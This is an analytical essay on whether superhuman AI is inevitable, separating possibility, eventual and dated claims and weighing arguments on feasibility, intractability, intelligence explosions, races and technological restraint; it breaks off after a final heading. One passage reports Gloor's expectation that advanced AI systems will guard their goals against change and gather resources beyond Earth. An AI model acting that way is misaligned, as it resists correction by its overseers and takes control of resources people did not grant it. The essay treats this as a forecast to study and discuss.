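# Is superhuman AI inevitable, and how do people estimate its probability?

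## What "inevitable" means, and how the claim is used to set priorities

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that matches humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and clearly exceeds them at many. Nobody has built it, but the idea is old. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people, and a century later the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Some people who now build AI treat its arrival as settled. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

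Others go further and argue that if machines that outthink people are coming anyway, influencing how those machines turn out should take priority over most other things a person could do with money or a career. How well this argument holds up depends a good deal on how people word the premise that such machines are coming.

### The terms

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive work at human level or above, but writers define the threshold differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests AI systems with the batteries that psychologists use on people. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*,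 Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems already are AGI, because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, against six families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, there was too little evidence to decide under a fifth, and the sixth does not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the results are weak evidence about the systems themselves, but they vary enough to justify checking how two forecasts define "AGI" before comparing them.

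Superintelligence usually means a higher level of capability. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition to halt its development, which describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He wrote this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Because the short definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer one with several ways to qualify. AI would count, for example, if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of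 hiring people. It would also count if it transformed society through surveillance or weapons while remaining worse than humans at much else, so transformative AI could arrive without superhuman AI. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in rain tomorrow should consider a bet on rain at nine-to-one odds fair. Karnofsky's credence in transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also lead to an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would lead to one of at least 1%. The gap between these two figures shows how far he thought his estimate might move.

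### Gloor's argument and Harris's talk

Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, last updated in 2019) argues at length for making AI a priority. He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that looks for ways to prevent suffering in the far future.

He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and infers that the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future, much as humans now dominate other animals wherever interests conflict. He then argues that human-level AI is plausible this century. He cites a survey of AI researchers and puts the chance that machines surpass human intelligence by 2100 above 15%, even on very conservative assumptions. If nobody finds the right design, he adds, engineers might eventually copy the brain's pattern of computation onto a computer. He also argues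 that progress would not have to stop at the human level, since natural selection did not optimize for intelligence or speed, and rockets already fly about 150 times as fast as a peregrine falcon.

Gloor expects most advanced AI systems to protect their goals from change and to gather resources, eventually beyond Earth. Such a system's goals could therefore determine what happens to an enormous amount of matter for a very long time, and the result might be a utopia or unprecedented suffering. He calls AI the "ultimate lever" because he thinks most of the good people do now will fade as societies change or collapse, whereas a superintelligent system might keep the same goals for millions of years. He argues that altruists should choose projects by their effect on futures that AI dominates, though he does not ask everyone to do technical AI work.

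Gloor calls superhuman AI "plausible" and never claims that it is inevitable. His argument doesn't require inevitability, because he bases his conclusion on a moderate probability combined with very large stakes. His forecast also assumes that civilisation does not collapse and that hardware progress does not stop altogether.

Magnus Vinding replied to Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph in 2018, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, and much of his reply concerns that opening definition. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power plants would supply no more energy. Achieving goals takes machines, fuel and other people as well as cognitive ability, and he thinks the essay switches between two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals, without saying so. Vinding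 also notes a shift in scope when Gloor says he has in mind any future in which biological human minds are no longer the dominant force. Vinding finds that future very plausible, but he argues that wanting to influence it is hardly different from wanting to influence the long term in general, and that it gives no special reason to focus on a few AI systems whose goals might decide everything. These objections don't dispute the forecast that AI will become superhuman at cognitive tasks, but they weaken the step from that forecast to the claim that such systems would run the world.

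Gloor also says that AI a century or more away could already merit serious concern, citing the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, humanity permanently stops improving its computers, and the only causes Harris can think of are disasters such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. Behind the other, improvement continues, and people eventually build machines smarter than themselves. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has to reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, or that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. The argument does not depend on the speed of progress. Harris says it would not matter if Moore's law (the old regularity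 by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) failed, because "we just need to keep going."

As stated, that is too strong. A runner who covers half of the remaining distance each minute keeps making progress but never arrives. AI could likewise improve by smaller and smaller amounts and level off below human ability. Harris's argument requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, which is an empirical question that his three assumptions don't settle. His two doors also leave out a deliberate and lasting decision to stop, about which he says only that there is "no brake to pull".

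Later in the TED talk, Harris responds to researchers who find it reassuring that superhuman AI may be 50 or 100 years away. He calls this a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will land in 50 years, and doubts that people would simply count down the months. This argument is better than the one about the doors because it adds the premise that preparation might take longer than the time left. Inevitability alone is no reason to act this year, but combined with that premise it is. The argument is strong if superhuman AI is 50 years away and very weak if it is 5,000 years away, so Harris needs a date after all.

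### Possible, eventual, dated

Three claims about superhuman AI are worth separating. The possibility claim is that people can build it. The eventual claim is that they will build it at some unspecified time. A dated claim is that they will build it by a stated year, with a stated probability.

Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, makes the first two claims within a few sentences. For the possibility claim, he argues that brains show mere matter can have general intelligence, and he sees no reason why a suitable computer could not have it too. For the eventual claim, he says people will probably build such machines "one day" unless they destroy themselves or meet their end some other way, but he gives no year.

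In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a system that could plausibly build its own successor will do AI research with no human involvement. This event is narrower than superhuman AI, since a machine might automate AI research and still lag elsewhere, but the forecast has the right form because people can check in January 2029 whether the event happened.

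If people build superhuman AI by 2036, they will have built it eventually, and if they ever build it, it is possible. A consistent person therefore cannot be more confident in the dated claim than in the eventual claim, or more confident in the eventual claim than in the possibility claim. The three probabilities can still differ widely. Someone can be 99% sure that superhuman AI is possible, 90% sure that people will eventually build it and 5% sure that they will do so by 2036.

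Public disagreements about AI are often only about timing. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that this was too far away for him to see how to work on it productively. Karnofsky found no systematic argument for such a long delay, though he allowed that Ng might be right about certain forms of advanced AI. The two may well agree that advanced AI will come eventually, but their disagreement about when mattered for funding. Karnofsky wrote that without his estimate of a 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority.

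In *On Inevitability* (August 2026), Borretti criticizes switching between these claims. He points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, and in that much time almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable too, because of thermodynamics if nothing else. So a speaker can get people to agree that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and then carry on as if this showed that people should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since one will die some day, it may as well be today.

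Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology, so AI will inevitably take over virtually all human jobs. They give no date, but say the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. They argue separately that full automation would be good for people. If that is right, it is a reason to hurry whether or not automation is inevitable.

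Gloor and Harris conclude instead that people should prepare, partly because the preparation time is uncertain. Borretti has another complaint about their side. He says safety researchers who take the arrival of superintelligence as fixed stop considering whether anyone could prevent it, and look for a way to make it turn out well even if no such way exists. He thinks the same belief motivates company executives who want to build it first and security officials who want to beat China to it. If he is right, people use the same premise, which gives no date, to support incompatible priorities, so something else must determine which priority they choose.

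He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. A speaker would then have to say, for instance, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He denies both claims, partly because so few companies can push the frontier forward. Specifying the number of years is an improvement, but it leaves the probability at 100%, which few careful forecasters would defend for any particular year. A dated claim lets both the probability and the number of years vary.

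"Inevitable" can also mean that nothing anyone does could prevent the outcome, which a number of years does not capture. Barnett and colleagues mean it this way when they say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". An outcome can be very likely and still be preventable. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and in the same post urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. These views are consistent, because he can expect superintelligence on the present course and still believe that people can change course.

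### A chance of 1% a year

Someone can consistently be almost certain that superhuman AI will arrive eventually and think it unlikely to arrive in the next decade. Suppose that in every year that begins without superhuman AI, there is a 1% chance that people build it. The chance of going n years without it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 years, 50% for 69 years, 63% for 100 years and over 99.99% for 1,000 years.

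The constant 1% is an illustration, not an estimate. The real chance surely changes from year to year with money, hardware, ideas and laws. But it is instructive to vary the made-up rate:

| Chance in each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
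| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Three people who held these rates would all expect superhuman AI within 10,000 years, but for the next ten years, one of them would think it about forty times as likely as another would. Knowing that someone thinks superhuman AI will arrive eventually therefore tells you almost nothing about how likely they think it is this decade.

The near-certainty on the right of the table also depends on an assumption, that the yearly chances continue indefinitely. Harris and Gloor both make an exception for the end of civilisation. To include such an exception in the calculation, suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that people build superhuman AI and a 0.1% chance that a catastrophe, a lasting ban or something else ends the effort for good. The chance that superhuman AI ever arrives is then ten in eleven, or about 91%. If the two yearly chances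 are equal, it is 50%. Even without a catastrophe or ban, the total would stay below certainty if the yearly chance of success shrank fast enough, for example because the remaining problems kept getting harder.

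## The argument that superhuman AI is possible and will become feasible

If superhuman AI is impossible, the chance that people will ever build it is zero, so the possibility claim comes first. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, argues for it in numbered steps, so a critic can point to the step that fails. The group thinks people will very likely create superhuman AI at some point. Half of its argument is about whether anyone will want to, and the other half is about feasibility, meaning whether people could build such systems if they tried.

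### From brains to machines

The argument starts from the fact that human brains exist, so some arrangements of matter can do everything people do. But AI Impacts notes that no single brain can do every job as well as the best person in that job. If a brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example, since people together can do any task as well as the most proficient person can. Its definition of superhuman AI likewise includes sets of systems that reach the required level together.

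AI Impacts also knows of no reason to think that brains are close to the limit of possible intelligence. People are at or near the limit on a few tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe or choosing lunch from a menu, though a machine might still order the lunch faster or more cheaply. In Go, machines turned out to be able to play better than people. AI Impacts says it has seen no careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across all tasks. Gloor gives a reason to expect a lot of room. Natural selection makes small changes to existing bodies, so it tends to get stuck on designs that no small change improves, and larger heads at birth would have killed too many mothers. It would be a strange coincidence if this process had found the best possible way to arrange matter into a mind.

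Machines also have some advantages over brains, which AI Impacts lists, drawing on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second, while computers can send signals at the speed of light, about a million times faster. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

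These ratios don't show how much faster a machine would think, because they compare components, and a computer may need many cycles to do what a neuron does in one firing. Copying is a more certain advantage. Each new surgeon needs years of training, but once a program has learned a skill, copies of it can run on a thousand machines the same day.

From this, AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible. Concluding that a *computer* could be superhuman requires a further premise about what brains do. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) draws on Alan Turing's 1936 work, which showed that a single general-purpose machine can run any algorithm. If human thinking is algorithmic, a computer with enough time and memory can reproduce it. Someone who denies that thinking is algorithmic can reject the conclusion about computers, but would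 still have to explain why people could never build some other physical device that works the way brains do.

### The waterfall

The weakest step in the argument is from "physically possible" to "people can build it", and AI Impacts itself gives the best counterexample. The water in Niagara Falls moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, so a waterfall with that pattern is possible, but people may never be able to recreate it on purpose. According to AI Impacts, it is hard to specify where all the water should go, and even with a good specification, tiny errors would grow until the copy no longer resembled the original.

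Computer science has similar cases. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters, and someone who has the string knows that some input produced it but may have no practical way to find one. An example closer to superhuman AI is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* explains that AIXI has to weigh every possible hypothesis about the world, which no real computer can do. So researchers can define an extremely intelligent agent without being able to build it.

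AI Impacts says that neither of the waterfall's problems seems to apply to intelligence, but it gives little argument. I think the case for that claim rests on how wide a range of systems would count as superhuman AI.

Recreating the waterfall is hard because it requires one exact arrangement of water. But billions of brains work, and no two have the same wiring, so someone building a mind can succeed with any of an enormous number of arrangements.

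Engineers also don't need a full specification of human thought before they start. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview by Mounk, the writer Robert Wright recalls that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was based on the premise that people would first describe human thought precisely and then put it into a machine. Developers of large language models skipped that stage. They chose a learning procedure and a mass of data, and training produced a system that works, though nobody fully understands how. This mostly answers the objection that engineers must specify an ability before they can build it, at least for the abilities AI already has, but it is weaker evidence about the abilities AI still lacks.

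Evolution also produced brains without a specification, but this is limited evidence of how likely such a process is to succeed. Anyone who asks how likely it is lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rarely that happens. Gloor allows that there may be planets with life where no intelligent civilisation ever evolved.

AI Impacts adds that AI already does many human-like things, such as writing and recognising images, and that it would be surprising if doing them at human level required completely different methods. It concludes that superhuman AI will very likely be feasible at some point.

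### Chalmers and his defeaters

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at human level; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI++ on the premises that there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

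He argues for human-level AI on the grounds that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that intelligent designers should be able to match what unintelligent evolution did. To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that people will create AI with an extendible method, one that they can keep improving to produce more intelligent systems. The last premise depends on machines designing better machines, with each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in design ability.

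Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. These are reasons why people who could build superhuman AI might not, rather than reasons to think it is impossible, so his conclusion is close to a claim that it is feasible on a timescale of centuries. He treats a possible limit on intelligence separately, as an obstacle that would make one of his premises false.

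The AI Impacts argument assumes much less than Chalmers's does. Its conclusion would be true even if engineers improved AI slowly and no machine ever designed its successor.

### Copying a brain

Gloor's fallback is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain onto a computer. It would require very powerful hardware, scanners with fine enough resolution, and enough neuroscience to know which details matter. Gloor thinks all three might be available well before 2100, though he describes the estimates as crude. Once one emulation worked, people could copy it a hundred times, run the copies faster than a brain, and reset them when they got tired.

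Gloor therefore argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence will probably never arrive, even if civilisation survives, must be confident both that better software will never produce it and that emulation will never work. He sees no good grounds for great confidence in either claim.

Vinding replies that many people doubt emulation is possible. Some think a single scan, however detailed, would miss how a brain changes as it works. Others think a digital computer cannot simulate the brain's physical complexity, or that it cannot solve the binding problem, the question of how a brain combines separate features into one experience. He also suspects that enthusiasts are biased, because many hope uploading their minds will save them from death.

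The worry about scanning is serious, but better instruments could resolve it, for instance by recording living brains over time. The binding problem matters less if the question is what an emulation could *do*, since Gloor's definitions leave open whether the system is conscious. A more basic problem with Gloor's argument is that both routes could fail for the same reason. If brains do something that computers cannot, neither software design nor emulation would work, so a sceptic may need only that one belief rather than the two Gloor asks for.

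Emulation would also produce a human mind first, and people could copy that mind without learning how to improve it. A thousand fast copies of a good engineer would do more work than any one person, but whether they would be superhuman at virtually all tasks depends on how much of human performance comes from speed and the number of people working.

### Whether "intelligence" is one thing

Vinding's objection that "intelligence" has two meanings also bears on feasibility. He notes that the tools people use to achieve their goals improve at their own pace. Most machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double at most a couple more times. He adds that if "superintelligence" means pursuing goals better than any human expert in virtually every area, the world economy is already superintelligent.

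This does not refute the claim that superhuman AI is possible, because that claim is about cognitive tasks, not engines. But Vinding is right that it matters whom we compare the machine with. A system that outperforms any individual chip designer may still be worse than a company of chip designers with their software and laboratories. AI Impacts compares AI with the most proficient individuals, and a machine could pass that test without being able to outdo humanity as a whole.

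In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) similarly complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI. Gloor does something very similar when he imagines an open-ended scale with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750. Pinker argues instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

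The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered with a letter of his own. He says GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for that to happen just below human level. He also cites evidence that abilities are correlated. Psychologists have found a general factor behind the cognitive abilities of rats, primates and birds, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores.

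His best reply is a comparison with size. Machines can be larger than people, as a cruise ship is, even though size isn't a single quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but little substance.

The statistical evidence is less persuasive than the ship example. Developers usually give a newer model more data and computing power, which improves many skills at once, so we would expect scores to rise together even if intelligence were not a single ability. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* reasonably objects that comparing one model to a preschooler and a later one to a high-school student assumes a single scale with meaningful distances on it, and that nobody has shown such a scale exists.

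But the claim that superhuman AI is possible doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, asks "Smarter at what?" By definition, superhuman AI is better than humans at many cognitive tasks and no worse at virtually all the rest. We can compare AI with humans on each task without combining the results into one score. Pinker's point about experiments doesn't rule out superhuman AI either, since human scientists also have to wait for their experiments.

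Pinker's objection does cast doubt on the expectation that progress on some tasks will carry over to all of them. Alexander admits that current AI is "spiky", far better at some things than at others. He replies that if it keeps improving, it will eventually beat humans even at its weakest tasks. This reply has the same gap as Harris's argument that people only need to keep going, because performance on the weakest tasks could level off below the human level.

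Pinker has a poor forecasting record on this subject. Alexander says Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much more intelligent. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable they would become. His record is a reason to discount his predictions, but not his point about what the word "intelligence" means.

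### A claimed proof that learning human cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle, but they argue that building such a machine isn't feasible. They claim to prove that creating one by learning from data is intractable, meaning the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations it must handle that no real project could supply them. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

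They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and any learning method she likes, including methods nobody has invented. From examples of situations and human behaviours, she has to find a program A of limited size that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures the length of the description that the situation needs. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If one behaviour in ten is human-like, guessing works 10% of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

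The proof works by contradiction, using a problem named Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to work out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could give it the labelled strings, test the resulting program on new ones, and see whether it beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so no such learning method can exist.

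The proof relies on the assumption that the learning method must work for any data-generating process that a computer can sample from efficiently. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out that human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

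He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can already learn. If one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the mathematics stays the same and implies that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks were already classifying them in 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

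One possible repair to van Rooij and colleagues' proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the hardest algorithms. Guerzhoy considers this argument and doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the written steps can go into the data and make learning easier. A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is best for all data, but a method whose biases suit the data can succeed where a search without them would fail. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij gives the theorem with the proviso "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and useful biases are such assumptions.

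Guerzhoy's rebuttal seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands.

He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that learning all of human cognition is tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that recent progress alone doesn't justify calling AGI literally inevitable. A forecaster who gives it an 80% chance needs good evidence but doesn't need a proof.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would be about imitating people, and a machine can outperform people without imitating them. Gloor describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program that was already superhuman.

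### Superhuman AI without an explosion

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, is among the most careful sceptical papers on this subject. It argues against the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human. Readers could easily mistake this for an argument against superhuman AI itself.

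Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that the slowest-improving input tends to limit growth, that hardware eventually runs into physical limits, and that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Vinding makes a similar point about slow inputs, arguing that a team of brilliant emulated engineers would not have mined and transported the materials for AlphaZero's hardware much faster.

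If Thorstad is right, Chalmers's last premise is doubtful, and so is Gloor's expectation that AI might go from human level to vastly superhuman in a short time. The claim that superhuman AI is possible is unaffected, because performance that rises at a steady linear rate eventually passes any fixed level, including the human one, unless something stops it. Physical limits could stop it, but human brains show that those limits are no lower than the human level. Slower growth would change when superhuman AI arrives and how much warning people get.

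### What the AI results of 2025 and 2026 change

In August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, AI Impacts treated the resemblance between AI and human abilities as only weak support for this argument. The resemblance is much stronger support now. In 2018 Vinding listed meaningful conversation among the things that computers still couldn't do. According to Alexander, critics in 2022 were pointing out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander now writes that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Common Dreams reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with the company's Claude chatbot, though nobody had verified it at the time of the report.

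If results like these hold up, they also support the claim that human brains are not at the limit, at least in mathematics. A proof that no human had found is hard to reconcile with the sceptical argument that language models, because they learn from human writing, might level off at the best of what humans have written.

The results matter less for the rest of the argument. Brains were an existence proof before anyone built a computer, and the results don't make the speed of light any better established. Progress in language models is almost no evidence about whether people can scan and emulate a brain. It doesn't rebut Vinding's objection either, because a machine that proves theorems can't necessarily build power plants. The intractability theorem is about how the required resources grow as situations get more complex, so no single impressive system could refute it. Guerzhoy makes the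 case against it.

AI's abilities also remain uneven. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step of a formal proof, which gives a learning system feedback on whether it succeeded. Nobody can check a business strategy or a diplomatic negotiation that way, and the outcome may take years to appear. People learn these skills from little feedback, so it is possible, but an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not show that current methods can do it.

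## Whether people will choose to build it

The second half of AI Impacts' argument is about motives, since people may choose not to build a machine even if it is feasible. Superhuman AI would do most human work better or more cheaply, and AI Impacts infers that it would be worth at least as much as the global labour market. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to workers, so the labour market is worth roughly $50 trillion a year. A developer who expected to keep only 1% of that would expect $500 billion a year.

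Superhuman AI could be worth a lot to the world without being worth much to its makers, but AI Impacts thinks they would keep a substantial share of the value, as the makers of other commercial software do. It calls this step of its argument "relatively uncertain" because social or legal consequences might outweigh the profits. The argument concludes only that the creation of superhuman AI "seems likely", which is weaker than the "very likely" in AI Impacts' summary.

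### Rivals

Competition is another motive. If a company fears superhuman AI but expects its rivals to build it anyway, it would lose its market by stopping and prevent nothing, whereas if its rivals did stop, it could win the whole market by continuing. It does better by continuing in either case, and rival companies and governments can reason the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, relies on both motives. The American Conservative reports his argument that the incentives are "unstoppable" because someone will claim a "$100 trillion opportunity", and if Americans don't, China will.

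Borretti objects that this gets the payoffs wrong. If superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, winning the race is worth nothing, and both China and the United States have selfish reasons to stop. That is correct for governments that are convinced of the danger, but not everyone in charge is convinced. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI is "almost completely good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). A builder might also accept some risk of disaster for a large enough chance of profit, especially if other people would suffer most of the harm.

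### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the technological completion conjecture, which doesn't depend on the motives of any particular builder. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, research priorities affect when people obtain a capability but not whether they do, because even a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a small effort is enough. For example, chips might keep getting cheaper for unrelated reasons until a small group can carry out an AI project that now requires a giant company.

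The conjecture doesn't apply if civilisation collapses or research stops everywhere. It would still apply under a ban on superhuman AI alone, because other research would continue, and it would be false if that ban held forever. So it matters how well people have held back other valuable technologies.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022), a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks economic forces are weaker than people commonly suppose. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists about ten technologies that she guesses are valuable, but that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include geoengineering, fracking, gene drives and human cloning.

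Human germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and therefore of its descendants, is one of the clearest cases of restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries prohibit the practice, and researchers worry about errors that a child would carry for life. Demand is also limited, since most parents who might pass on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Grace points out that countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive. For at least six years after the 2018 announcement, no other scientist announced such a birth. The restraint may not last. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive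 raised money to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Nuclear power has a more mixed record. American utilities ordered many reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s. Then construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened the public. American regulators authorised no new reactor for more than thirty years after 1978, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Some of this was due to economics, so not all of it counts as restraint. Borretti cites nuclear power as a precedent for stopping AI, but exaggerates in calling it "effectively illegal everywhere". France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China keeps building them. In 2024, the owner of an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, announced that it would restart the reactor to sell power to Microsoft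 for its data centres.

Some restrictions are temporary. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. An early trial had alarmed doctors because some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. The ban delayed research by about three decades, but researchers resumed work after it ended.

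These cases are good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology for decades, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent one forever. He Jiankui edited human embryos before anyone stopped him, and hundreds of reactors were running before Germany closed its own. A rule against germline editing can still be fairly successful if one scientist breaks it, but a single violation of a ban on superhuman AI would be enough to make the claim that it will eventually be built true.

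Human cloning is a closer parallel. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but nobody has produced credible evidence of cloning a person. Unlike superhuman AI, though, human cloning offers hardly anyone the chance to make a fortune.

Grace also gives an example in which nobody was trying to hold the technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. So a huge need doesn't guarantee quick development. But people did eventually develop penicillin, as one would expect from Bostrom's conjecture.

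We can't tell from her list how often restraint works, because she chose cases where it had some success and did not count the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. But she is complaining that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, not arguing that anyone can stop AI forever.

### How many groups could build it

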